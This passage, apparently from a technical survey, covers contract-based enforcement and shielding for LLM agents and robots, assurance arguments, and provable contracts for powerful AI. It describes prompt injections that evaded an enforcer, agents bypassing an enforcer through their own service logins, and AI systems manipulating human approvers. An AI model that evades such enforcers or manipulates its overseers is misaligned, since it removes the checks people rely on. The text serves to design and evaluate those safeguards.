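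In the main result, the monitor found about 6.2 soft violations per session in agents with the contract and 0.1 in agents without it. Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. That explanation is hard to accept, because the 0.1 comes from checking the second group's recorded answers against the same clauses afterwards. Either both groups received the same check and the agents with the contract broke more soft clauses, or the checks differed and the two numbers aren't comparable.

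When the monitor detected a soft violation, it prompted the model once to correct its answer. In longer sessions, this always worked for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3.

Soft clauses are reasonable for tone, length or cost warnings. Payments, deletions and disclosures need hard clauses and an enforcer that acts before the tool call runs.

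### How failures show

When a clause doesn't capture what people meant, the log shows no violation, and the problem surfaces through a customer's complaint. For example, Sikaroudi's keyword test for confirmation accepts "yes, but not that one." Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. A confirmation button would fix the first problem and another clause would fix the second, but some rules can't be written as formulas. An agent with permission to edit a file can deliberately insert an error, and a record of files and labels can't distinguish that from honest work. Sistla and colleagues report that 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other required a person or another language model to read the content.

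Prompt injections can get through in the same way. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, while others put false information in its reply to the user. In the remaining 18%, the attacker got the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate values.

If a tool's description omits an effect, the enforcer's record will disagree with somebody else's. Suppose the Aurora accepts a booking for 900 euros but its reply gets lost, and the tool's description wrongly says that an error means no charge. The agent books again, and the record shows 900 euros when the family owes 1,800. The agent can then correctly prove from that record that another 900-euro night fits the budget, which brings the real total to 2,700. The remedy is to count the money as spent as soon as the request goes out and to compare the record regularly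 with the bank statement.

Sistla and colleagues found errors of this kind by having a language model attack their own system. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version. The errors were in the part that translates a command's effects into basic actions, which the proofs about the policy don't cover. After two rounds of repairs, the attacks no longer succeeded.

An enforcer can check only the calls that pass through it. If the agent has another way to reach the same service, such as its own login to the booking site, the enforcer can't hold it to the contract there. A booking or deleted file that matches no entry in the enforcer's log is a sign that this has happened. The standard precaution is to run the agent in isolation and give only the enforcer the passwords and payment details. If the enforcer can't inspect what passes through a channel, it should block the channel,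 even though this also stops some legitimate work.

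## Dividing a contract among components and agents

Few robots come from a single team. For the hospital robot, one company might write the perception software, which finds people in the sensor data, while another supplies the motors and a third writes the controller. Each company works to its own contract, but the robot can breach the hospital's contract even if all three companies keep theirs.

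Suppose the perception software must report the distance to the nearest person to within 0.1 m, assuming that the robot turns no faster than 0.8 rad/s (about 46° per second). In faster turns, the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up. The controller must keep the reported distance at 0.5 m or more while the robot is moving. A visitor steps out of a doorway, and the controller steers the robot around her at 1.5 rad/s. The perception software reports 0.6 m when the real distance is 0.3 m. The controller has kept its contract, because the reported distance stayed above 0.5 m. The perception software has also kept its contract, because its accuracy guarantee doesn't apply when the robot turns faster than 0.8 rad/s. But the robot has passed a walking visitor at 0.3 m, which breaches its overall contract.

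It can also happen without a fast turn. If the controller's designers treat the reported distances as exact, they will let the robot approach people until the reported distance is 0.4 m. The perception contract allows the reported distance to be 0.1 m too high, so the real distance may be 0.3 m.

### Refinement, composition and quotient

Engineers can prevent such gaps by calculating with contracts. The formulas are simplest if each guarantee already includes the exemption for a broken assumption, so from here on G stands for what was previously written G ∪ ¬A.

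*Refinement* means that one contract can safely replace another. The contract (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

A contract refines another if it allows every environment the other allows and guarantees at least as much. For example, the hospital's contract requires the robot to stay at least 0.4 m from people and assumes they move at up to 1.6 m/s. A contract that keeps the robot at least 0.5 m from people who move at up to 2.0 m/s refines it.

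*Composition* gives the contract of two parts working together:

((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

When two parts are combined, they keep both guarantees. Their surroundings must satisfy both parts' assumptions, except in behaviours that the two parts never produce. For example, the perception software may assume that the robot turns at 0.8 rad/s or less. If the controller guarantees this, nobody outside the robot has to ensure it.

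The *quotient* answers the question a project manager has when every part but one is fixed: what must the missing part do? If the whole system has the contract (A, G) and the fixed parts together have (A₁, G₁), the missing part needs the contract

(A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁))

The missing part may rely on the surroundings (A) and on the guarantee of the fixed parts (G₁). It must ensure the guarantee of the whole system (G) and everything the fixed parts assume (A₁). To see why this is enough, take any behaviour in which the surroundings satisfy A and every part keeps its contract. The behaviour lies in A ∩ G₁, so the missing part's guarantee places it in G ∩ A₁, and therefore in G.

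The quotient is also the weakest requirement on the missing part that makes the whole system safe, because every other such requirement refines it. It therefore leaves the designer of that part as much freedom as safety allows.

The quotient requires the hospital's controller to keep a real distance of at least 0.4 m while moving, and to turn no faster than 0.8 rad/s. The controller can't measure the real distance, so an engineer has to replace the first condition with a stronger one on the reported distance, such as at least 0.5 m plus an allowance for the report's age.

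### A warehouse robot with one part missing

Damera and colleagues tested this method in October 2026 on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to drive 12 m across open floor at no more than 0.5 m/s and stop accurately at a dock within 90 s. A worker crossed its path, timed so that the two would meet if the robot never gave way. Until it docked, the robot had to stay at least 0.40 m from the worker, even while standing still. The researchers fixed the perception, localization and motors, and a language model had to supply the controller.

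The model received one of three task descriptions:

- The *derived requirement* is the quotient, rewritten in terms of signals the controller can observe. It includes the limits on turning that the fixed parts assume. It also adds up every possible error in the reported distance. At full speed, with a report 0.40 s old, the controller must keep a reported distance of about 1.64 m to guarantee a real one of 0.40 m.
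- The *mission-only requirement* treats the reports as exact and current. It asks for a reported distance of 0.40 m, the speed limit and an accurate stop, and omits the turning limits.
- The *plain-language task* lists the errors and turning limits of all the fixed parts in words, but leaves the model to work out the margins.

The model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 that ran on a workstation. It had six attempts to write a complete controller and six to write a smaller program that adjusts the commands of an existing route follower. None passed the tests for its task. The model then had to choose from 384 ready-made designs, so the live results below are for designs that it selected rather than wrote.

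Each task had its own version of the tests, covering 482 simulated scenarios. The stand-ins for the fixed parts performed about as badly as their contracts allow in the tests for the derived requirement and the plain-language task, but perfectly in those for the mission-only requirement. The derived requirement admitted 12 of the 384 designs, all of which were safe even with the fixed parts at the limits of their contracts. The mission-only requirement admitted 112, of which 88 were unsafe at those limits. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a perfect stand-in makes no errors and has no assumptions for the controller to violate.

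The model's first choice under the mission-only requirement happened to be safe. Damera and colleagues had it choose another twenty times, and three of those choices were unsafe. They ran the first of the three in the full simulation, along with two controllers they had written themselves:

| Design | Kept the contract in 30 standard episodes | Kept it in the hardest conditions | Closest approach |
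|---|---|---|---|
| Selected under the derived requirement | 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Selected under mission-only, first choice | 30 | not run | 1.57 m |
| Selected under mission-only, unsafe choice | 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Selected under the plain-language task | 30 | not run | 1.22 m |
| Written by hand to the derived requirement | 30 | not run | 1.56 m |
| Written by hand to the mission-only requirement | 0 | not run | contact in 29 episodes |

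Like the safe selections, the unsafe one didn't fail in the standard episodes. It failed only after Damera and colleagues searched for difficult conditions that every fixed part's contract still allowed, so its 6 failures in 22 episodes are a poor estimate of how often it would fail in ordinary use. Even for the safe designs, 30 episodes without a failure are too few to rule out rare failures.

The controller in the last row is the most dramatic result, but Damera and colleagues wrote it, not a language model. They made it follow the mission-only requirement to the letter, and it passed an early version of the tests that had only 98 scenarios. It shows that a controller can pass such tests and then hit people. The three unsafe choices out of twenty are better evidence of what a language model might do, though they all came from one small model and one menu.

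The study doesn't show that formulas are safer than plain language. The design selected under the plain-language task was safe, but that task's tests also set the fixed parts to their limits and checked the real distance, so they would probably have rejected an unsafe design. Safety depended on the tests accounting for the other components' errors.

An advantage of a derived requirement is that engineers can recalculate it when a component changes. Damera and colleagues allowed the perception reports to be up to 0.80 s old instead of 0.40 s and retested 288 of the simpler designs. The number of safe designs fell from 24 to 12, and the quotient admitted exactly the safe designs both times. The mission-only requirement admitted the same 120 designs both times. The version written for the controller's own signals went from admitting 12 designs to admitting none, because its safety margins had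 become too cautious.

Another experiment reproduced the problem of the swerving hospital robot. The localization software guarantees an accurate position at rest only if the robot turned at 1.0 rad/s or less just before stopping. A controller that spun at 1.2 rad/s before docking passed every test that checked only the mission and failed every test of the derived requirement. In all nine full simulations, the robot reported that it had docked when it was 0.26 m from the dock.

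The quotient is only as reliable as the contracts it is computed from. Before the comparison, Damera and colleagues had to correct four limits in those contracts and repair part of the perception software. They later reversed the roles and had the model write part of the perception software for a fixed controller. This time the model's code passed, and it kept the contract in all 30 episodes, after a first live run had exposed a lost laser scan, which the tests hadn't covered.

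### Shields for several agents

The parts of a robot can share one enforcer, but separate robots usually need their own. Suppose two delivery robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each can wait or enter:

| | Robot B waits | Robot B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A waits** | safe | safe |
| **Robot A enters** | safe | collision |

If each robot's shield must guard against anything the other robot might do, neither robot can ever enter. A central shield could permit the three safe combinations, but it would have to coordinate the robots at every step. It would also need a single model of all the robots, which quickly becomes too large to compute as the number of robots grows.

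Separate shields become less restrictive if each robot can rely on the others to meet their obligations. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) demonstrates this with a line of cars. Each car must stay less than 200 m behind the one in front without hitting it. No car in the middle can guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. Each car is therefore allowed to assume that the car behind won't hit it, and that car's shield guarantees this. The last car has no car behind it, so the reasoning can start there without the assumption.

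This greatly reduces computation time. For three cars and a maximum distance reduced to 50 m, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. A local shield took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

The two robots at the doorway don't have a natural order. If A's contract assumes that B gives way and B's assumes that A does, the argument is circular, and they may collide. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* solves this problem by checking all the obligations together:

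1. Propose one obligation for each agent, such as "B waits while A is at the doorway".
2. Check that the obligations together imply the safety rule for the whole group.
3. Add the automata for the obligations to the world model and run the removal algorithm used for a single shield, with a stricter test. A state stays only if each agent can have a list of actions such that every combination of listed actions is safe.
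4. Accept the contract if the starting state survives.

At the doorway, A's list could be "wait or enter" and B's just "wait". Both combinations are safe, so the robots can choose without communicating. The same induction as for a single shield proves that this remains true for ever.

Several contracts may pass, and some are more useful than others. While the agents learn their task, a selection program tries the accepted contracts and increasingly uses those under which the agents earn the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so all the agents follow the same contract throughout each episode.

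The method was tested on six simulated tasks. In one, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back until it arrives. With an ordinary shield, the runner has to stay away from the doors in case the others leave their plates. The contract obliges the others to stay, so the runner can go through. For three of the tasks, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the full safety rule. In the other three, agents with contracts scored higher than agents with ordinary separate shields and came close to the results of central control.

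These were small worlds with two or three agents, and the guarantee depends on an accurate finite model. Each agent must also be able to work out its own safe actions from what it observes. The search for useful obligations was also limited. The program examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts per task and accepted at most 390, all built from short formulas about facts that people had chosen. It considered only two candidates for the pressure plates, so that result shows that a good contract helps, but not that the program can find one.

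### Traffic rules as a contract

Cars on a public road come from many manufacturers, so nobody can compute matching shields for all of them. But the cars could all follow the same published rules. Phan-Minh (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that this would let self-driving cars predict each other's behaviour with much more certainty and make it easier to assign blame after an accident.

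*Rules of the Road* defines such a contract for cars on a grid of streets. Every car must always have a safe backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. At each step, the cars ahead decide first. Each car picks its preferred action using a ranked list of ten rules, and if that action is a lane change into another car's way, it sends that car a request. The car that has gone longest without making progress gets priority. If one car has been stuck for four steps and another for two, the first goes ahead and its count of stuck steps returns to zero, while the second car's count rises to three, which improves its chances next time.

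The safety proof uses the invariant that every car has a safe backup plan. The rules allow only actions that cause no collision and leave every car's backup plan safe. So if the invariant holds at one step, it holds at the next.

A separate proof shows that every car eventually reaches its destination if traffic is light. Without that condition, cars could fill a closed loop of streets and all end up waiting for the car in front. If the smallest loop has M cells, not counting intersections, the whole network must contain fewer than M − 1 cars. With a smallest loop of 40 cells, the city can have at most 38 cars. This limit is probably much stricter than necessary, because 300 simulated runs with more cars than the proof allows had no collisions or permanent jams. But only 36% to 77% of the cars, depending on the map, had arrived when the runs ended after 250 steps.

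*Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) gives a set of traffic contracts that prevent all collisions if every road user follows them. The contracts are written in signal temporal logic, the language used earlier for the clause about children. Preliminary evidence suggests that they are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for safe human driving.

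### When a driver has not signed

*Rules of the Road* assumes that cars know each other's positions and intentions without error, that every intersection has traffic lights, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Most importantly, it assumes that everybody follows the rules. Human drivers are not bound by the contract, so the proof no longer holds if even one of them is on the road.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s, needs 0.5 s to respond, and has a safe backup plan. A human driver then leaves it without one by moving into its lane 8 m ahead, at the same speed, and immediately braking hard. Even if the self-driving car brakes equally hard, it travels 10 m before braking, so it hits the other car.

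The contract can still protect the cars that follow it from each other, as long as one driver's violation doesn't void it for everyone. For road users who don't follow it, designers can choose from the same range of assumptions as in the hospital corridor, from the physical worst case to probabilistic traffic models like those of DeCastro, Liebenwein and colleagues.

They could also assume that human drivers mostly behave as though they had agreed to the contract. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, checked selected traffic scenarios against the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model for driverless cars described earlier, and found that violations were infrequent. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the scenarios, response times and braking limits they chose, and a car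 that meets thousands of drivers a week will also meet some who break the rules.

In a hospital, the parties that can sign a contract are easier to identify. Robots from two suppliers can follow a shared rule for which goes first at a doorway, and the hospital can refuse to buy a robot that doesn't comply. Patients and visitors can't sign the contract, so their behavior belongs in its assumptions.

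### Contracts between safety layers

Engineers can also divide a contract by the kind of danger each check covers. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that an agent built on a language model needs at least three separately certified layers. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

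- The *user layer* checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules before the robot starts. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
- The *operational layer* checks whether the surroundings are ones in which the robot may work. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way.
- The *functional layer* checks the robot's motion continuously. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

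Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers because the robot must make its checks at different times. It must check its orders before it acts, can check its surroundings only after observing them, and can check its movement only while it is moving. They conclude that any design with fewer than three layers either omits one of these checks or implicitly contains all three layers.

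Bensalem and colleagues are right that no check in the pharmacy can establish who will be in the corridor ten minutes later. But one program can check different things at different times. The shield for the hospital's rule about entering rooms already does this by tracking the nurse's permission together with the robot's position and speed. Bensalem and colleagues would call this a layered design with hidden boundaries, but then their claim is almost impossible to refute, since any single program that performs all the checks counts as three layers.

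Two further points weaken the claim that three layers are necessary. The argument against merging the operational and functional layers depends on the assessment of the surroundings being final before the robot moves. But in the paper's own example, the robot finds rearranged furniture in Room 18, and the operational layer issues new limits mid-task. Also, an agent that only books hotels doesn't move, so its functional layer would have little to do.

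The practical case for separate layers is better. Engineers can test and replace each layer without recertifying the others, provided its new contract refines the old one. They can also estimate the safety of the whole system. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three succeed with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, however their failures are related. With Bensalem and colleagues' illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, that is 0.77. If each layer's success also makes the next layer more likely to succeed, their estimate rises to 0.857, but about one plan in seven would still fail. One weak layer limits the whole system. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the lower bound is only 0.73 even with both other layers at 0.99.

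Separate layers need contracts for the same reason the parts of the warehouse robot do. The hospital robot's braking filter assumes a dry floor, so the operational layer must keep the robot out of freshly mopped corridors or give the filter a lower braking figure. If the engineers compute the operational layer's contract as a quotient, it will automatically include this duty.

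## Judging whether the guarantee holds in the real world

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a robot with a proof that it "always" keeps its distance from people, and the hospital's safety officer must decide whether to accept the claim. Every theorem of this kind proves that the robot never breaks a clause if the model of the world is right, the sensors stay within their stated error, the enforcer runs in time, and nothing bypasses the enforcer.

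"Always" means in every behaviour that meets these conditions. A correct proof rules out exceptions among those behaviours, but it can't show that the conditions hold in the hospital. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a proof relates a system to a model of it, but doesn't relate that model to the world. A computer can check the proof, so the safety officer should spend the available time checking whether the conditions hold.

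### Seven assumptions behind one theorem

Ciliberto and colleagues list the conditions for their own theorem, which covers agents that must attach a proof to every tool call. Each of the seven has a counterpart for the robot:

| Assumption | Travel agent | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | The software that verified the braking rule makes no logical errors |
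| Coverage | A tool's description includes every state that can arise during a call | The model includes every way the robot and the people near it can move |
| Start and control | The contract starts with every clause satisfied, and the Airlock keeps it so between calls | The robot starts at rest, and its fallback braking works |
| Execution integrity | The call that runs is the one whose proof the Airlock checked | The motors receive the command that the enforcer checked, on time |
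| Fidelity | The record describes the real bookings, payments and messages | The recorded positions describe the real ones |
| Adequacy | If the record satisfies the clauses, the family is protected | If the recorded positions satisfy the clauses, people are safe |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | Nothing reaches the wheels without passing the enforcer |

None of the seven is about the agent's intentions or skill. The hospital can therefore change the robot's navigation software without repeating the assessment, as long as the new software runs behind the same enforcer. For the same reason, a supplier's account of how carefully it trained the controller is not evidence for the guarantee.

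Isolation often fails in ordinary ways, such as a maintenance port that sends commands straight to the motors. A less obvious leak occurs when a software agent's language model runs on another company's computers. That company receives everything the agent reads, even when every tool call passes the check, so a clause about who may see patients' records has to count the company as a recipient.

Ciliberto and colleagues also cite studies of formally verified software, which found that failures came from the specifications and from interactions with unverified components. This suggests that fidelity and adequacy deserve the most careful checking.

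### Fidelity and adequacy

Ciliberto and colleagues use a relation ρ(w, s), which holds when the agent's record s is a valid description of the real world's state w. Fidelity requires ρ to hold when the contract starts and to keep holding through every action and outside change. If ρ(w, s) holds before an action, ρ(w′, s′) must hold at every instant while the action runs, where w′ and s′ are the state and the record at that instant.

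A valid description doesn't have to be exact. A record that 900 euros are committed is still valid if the hotel has charged 870. Similarly, the robot's engineers can let "gap 1.4 m" mean that the real gap is at least 1.4 m. If the sensors can be wrong by 0.1 m, the robot records 1.4 m when it measures 1.5 m, so the description stays valid despite the error.

The engineers also have to decide whether each entry describes a past event or the present situation. If a hotel confirms a booking at noon and cancels it at one o'clock, the entry "The hotel confirmed the booking at noon" is still true, but "The family has a room" is now false, even though the record hasn't changed. Records of people's positions go out of date much faster. A measurement taken 0.4 s ago correctly describes where a nurse was then, but she may have walked 0.64 m since.

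Entries recording that nothing was found need particular care. An empty mailbox, even when read correctly, shows that no message is waiting only if the mail service keeps every message until the agent has dealt with it. A scan that detects nobody shows that the corridor is empty only if the scanner detects everyone who could be there.

Adequacy is the step from the record to safety:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w)

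C(s) means that the record satisfies the clauses, and Safe(w) means that the world is as the parties want it. For the travel budget, the real charges are at most the recorded commitments, and the clause limits those commitments to 2,000 euros, so the real charges are also at most 2,000 euros.

But somebody also has to write Safe as a formula. If the hospital defines it as "the robot is at rest or at least 0.4 m from everyone", adequacy is easy to prove, but the proof doesn't show that 0.4 m is enough for a man with a walking frame. The hospital wants nobody to get hurt, and the evidence that 0.4 m achieves this has to come from trials and injury reports.

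### Who answers for each assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties write down how they deal with each assumption. They can prove it from more basic ones, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or accept the risk openly. For the robot, the supplier might prove the braking rule and take responsibility for the scanner. The hospital's cleaning manager might take responsibility for keeping the robot out of wet corridors. Everyone might accept the risk that somebody runs round a corner. If nobody has dealt with an assumption in one of these ways, the safety officer should refuse the claim.

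A promise to pay for damage is not evidence. A supplier may offer generous compensation without knowing how often its scanner misses a patient.

Responsibility also has to be clear after an incident. The scoring program of Damera and colleagues attributes a breach of the clearance to whichever condition failed first. If the scanner loses a patient half a second before the robot comes too close, the scanner is at fault. But if the scanner lost her because the controller was turning faster than the scanner's contract allows, the controller is at fault. To apply this rule, the hospital needs accurately timed logs from every component.

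### Failures and their signs

The most dangerous failure does not appear in the robot's own log. Suppose the scanner misses a patient lying on the floor. The log shows an empty corridor, the enforcer correctly allows full speed based on that data, and no breach is recorded even after the robot hits the patient. Only an independent source, such as a ceiling camera or a witness, can reveal what happened.

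A late control cycle is visible as a gap between timestamps. The enforcer may let the robot keep full speed because braking one cycle later would still be soon enough. If a person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, every 0.1 s of delay in that next cycle reduces the distance between them by 0.26 m. With no spare distance, a delay of 0.3 s means the robot hits the person while still moving at 0.42 m/s.

If their controller braked more than 200 times in a simulated episode because it had missed deadlines, Damera and colleagues reran the episode on a less busy computer and counted the second run. This is fair for comparing controllers, but an acceptance test should count the first run, because the hospital can't repeat an encounter with a patient.

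The model monitor can detect a slippery floor only when the robot brakes, and the robot may not brake hard until it meets somebody. A short test stop in an empty stretch of corridor solves this problem. From 0.5 m/s, the robot should stop in about 6 cm, but on the wet floor it needs 12.5 cm.

The model may also omit an effect. Suppose the engineers treated closed doors as walls. When the robot passes an automatic door, the sensor detects it and opens the door, and a visitor waiting behind the door steps out 1.0 m in front of the robot. At full speed, the robot needed 1.97 m of clearance. The log then contains a change that the model rules out, from nobody nearby to somebody at 1.0 m.

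Finally, a clause may forbid the wrong thing. Even the ceiling camera then agrees with the log that the robot kept every clause.

The safety officer can ask for a test and a monitor for each of these failures:

| Failure | Test before acceptance | Monitor in service |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Put wheelchairs, crutches and people on the floor in the robot's path, and compare its record with a ceiling camera | A second sensor of a different kind, with an alarm when the two disagree |
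| Late control cycle | Load the computer as heavily as possible and record the longest time between commands | A separate timer that brakes if no command arrives for 0.2 s |
| Slippery floor | Measure stopping distances on every floor surface, dry and wet, with a full load | A test stop on each round, and a comparison of all braking with the prediction |
| Missing effect | Replay recordings from the building and look for changes the model rules out | The same comparison while the robot works |
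| Wrong clause | Search for behaviours that keep every clause, and ask nurses whether they are acceptable | Reports of injuries, near misses and complaints, matched against the log |

For the last test, Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI assistants that look for such behaviours before anyone signs the contract. An assistant might find, for instance, that the robot can park across a ward door during a fire alarm.

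In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues recommend building monitors like these into the robot. The robot would carry one formal description of how each of its parts should behave and another of the limits within which the authorities certified it. If a sensor that should deliver 20 updates a second delivers only 10, the robot can stop relying on it or call an operator. A sensor that delivers wrong data on time is harder to catch, because the robot then needs a description of what plausible data look like.

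### What clean test runs add

If the robot breaches its contract in a fraction p of encounters, the chance that n independent encounters all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% whenever p is greater than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n encounters without a breach, this number is therefore the 95% upper bound on the breach probability. For large n it is close to 3/n. If the robot meets 200 people a day, the bound works out as follows:

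| Clean encounters | Time to collect them | Upper bound on p | Breaches the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | under a day | 0.095 | 19 a day |
| 3,000 | 15 days | 0.001 | one every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 150 days | 0.0001 | one every 50 days |
| 3,000,000 | 41 years | 0.000001 | one every 14 years |

If a single breach occurs, the hospital needs about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000 to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the supplier then repairs the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier encounters involved different software.

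The bound holds only if the encounters are independent and randomly sampled from the conditions in which the robot will work. Thirty thousand encounters with the same twenty nurses, who have learned to step aside, provide little evidence about how the robot will behave around visitors. The test also needs a reliable way to detect breaches, which the robot's own log does not provide.

The bound also fails when conditions change. Damera and colleagues' unsafe warehouse controller ran 30 standard episodes without breaching the contract, which supports a bound of 0.095. That bound is correct for standard episodes but didn't apply to harder ones, where the controller breached the contract in 6 of 22.

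A hospital needs random tests to estimate how often a robot fails and a deliberate search for difficult conditions to find out how it fails. It can also test the assumptions one at a time, which is much faster than waiting for breaches. Engineers can brake a robot 3,000 times in a few days, and 3,000 stops without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of brake failure.

Testing alone can't show that failures are very rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, whose catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion hours. Testing one system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without one.

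Engineers work around this by combining tests with reasons to believe the design has no faults. If careful analysis makes them 95% confident of that, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n without one are likely. They can then start with a small fleet and extend the claim as experience grows. The small program that enforces the robot's braking rule is simple enough to analyze this way, but the neural network that recognizes people isn't, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough.

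So the safety officer can reasonably accept a narrower claim than "the guarantee always holds". It might cover dry floors, people who move at up to 1.6 m/s, and the kinds of patients who took part in the trials. It should lapse whenever the supplier changes the scanner, the brakes or the enforcer.

### Provable contracts for powerful AI

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed applying the same idea to AI systems far more capable than a delivery robot, through *provable contracts*. A provable contract is a formal rule that runs on secure hardware. The hardware carries out an AI system's action only if the system supplies a proof that the action obeys the rule. A *meta-contract* restricts how anyone may create or change other contracts.

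They argue that this would work even for a superintelligent system with bad intentions, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro notes that a 708-line Python program can check proofs in one formal language. He considers human approval a poor substitute because people think too slowly and an AI system could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them.

The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* retells the proposal's main example. Terrorists want to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software would reject dangerous designs, and neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones would run without a proof of safety. The attackers would have to defeat all of these checks.

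The main objection is that some harms can't yet be defined or modeled well enough to prove that a system avoids them. A drone's controller can prove that a flight stays outside a city, because the rule is about positions. A DNA synthesizer can check that an order matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. But a proof that a new sequence is harmless would need an accurate model of what it does in human bodies, and nobody has one. Social harm is even harder to rule out. The proposal is also meant to stop automated accounts from manipulating the media, but people don't agree on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Fisher and colleagues think no finite model can accurately describe even a robot's physical surroundings.

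One reply from supporters is that a model needs to cover only what the rule mentions, and it can be cautious instead of accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues take this approach, and they also avoid modeling the agent's reasoning. For example, a synthesizer could accept only sequences from an approved list, which requires no model of the human body. But it would also reject most new medicines.

Omohundro also argues that most disciplines already have precise foundations, set out in textbooks that language models could translate into formal language. The formal versions tend to be 4 to 10 times as long, and Omohundro acknowledges that the work will take "enormous effort". The translations would also reproduce the textbooks' gaps, which are largest in biology and social life, where there is the most dispute.

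Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody knows how to formalize "don't let humanity go extinct", and suggest solving simpler problems in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure first. Even for these problems, the contract depends on hardware that nobody can tamper with. Omohundro concedes that this is much harder to ensure when the attacker owns the device, as a terrorist with a drone does.

Provable contracts are most convincing where harm can occur only through a few measurable channels, such as payments, file access or a drone's position. But even an enforceable contract can serve a harmful purpose. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that two parties could use an unbreakable contract to coordinate against others or to make a threat more credible.

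### What better theorem provers change

Provable contracts once faced a second objection, that AI systems couldn't write the proofs. The best provers Omohundro cites solved about 90% of a benchmark of school and competition problems. By late 2026, language models were writing long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, and they could write them for software too. Ciliberto and colleagues cite work in which a language model developed a substantial proof that a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, is correct.

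With provers this strong, engineers can verify much more of the enforcer's software, and can prove adequacy once they have written all its terms as formulas.

A theorem prover needs an exact statement to prove. Engineers can write one for a compiler, but nobody has one for "the robot doesn't endanger patients". It also can't establish that the scanner detects a man on the floor, or that the corridor is dry.

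### World models and the ARIA programme

The British research agency ARIA has already redirected its funding accordingly. Its Safeguarded AI programme develops *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach that combines a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI's actions meet the specification within the model. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in early 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

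The original plan included a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that this would need. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped this phase and focused on the mathematical tools instead, because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the same abilities soon. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now turning to applications, probably in cybersecurity and microelectronics first. People designed most of what the model has to describe in both fields, which makes an accurate model much more achievable.

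A notebook from the research lab Ink & Switch describes one of the programme's modelling languages. The language extends Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places. For example, a token representing a tanker might move from "at the depot" to "on the road". The extension lets tokens also carry quantities that change continuously and partly at random. Two Dutch researchers developed the language in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions.

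One example is a factory's tank of liquid nitrogen. The supplier sends more whenever the factory has used 8 units. A computer can check every state of a simple model of this arrangement, and it finds one in which deliveries stop permanently. If enough nitrogen evaporates, the tank runs empty before the factory has used 8 units. Production then stops, so the factory never reaches 8 units and the supplier never sends more. This result is a proof about the model, and the check found the fault only because somebody had included evaporation in the model.

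Such proofs need a finite number of states. If the level in the tank can be any real number, the computer can't list every state, and Ink & Switch calls extending formal guarantees to these models an open research problem. Until somebody solves it, these larger models can provide estimates but not proofs. Special sampling methods can estimate a probability of one in a billion without billions of simulated runs, for instance by making rare events more common in the simulation and correcting the result afterwards.

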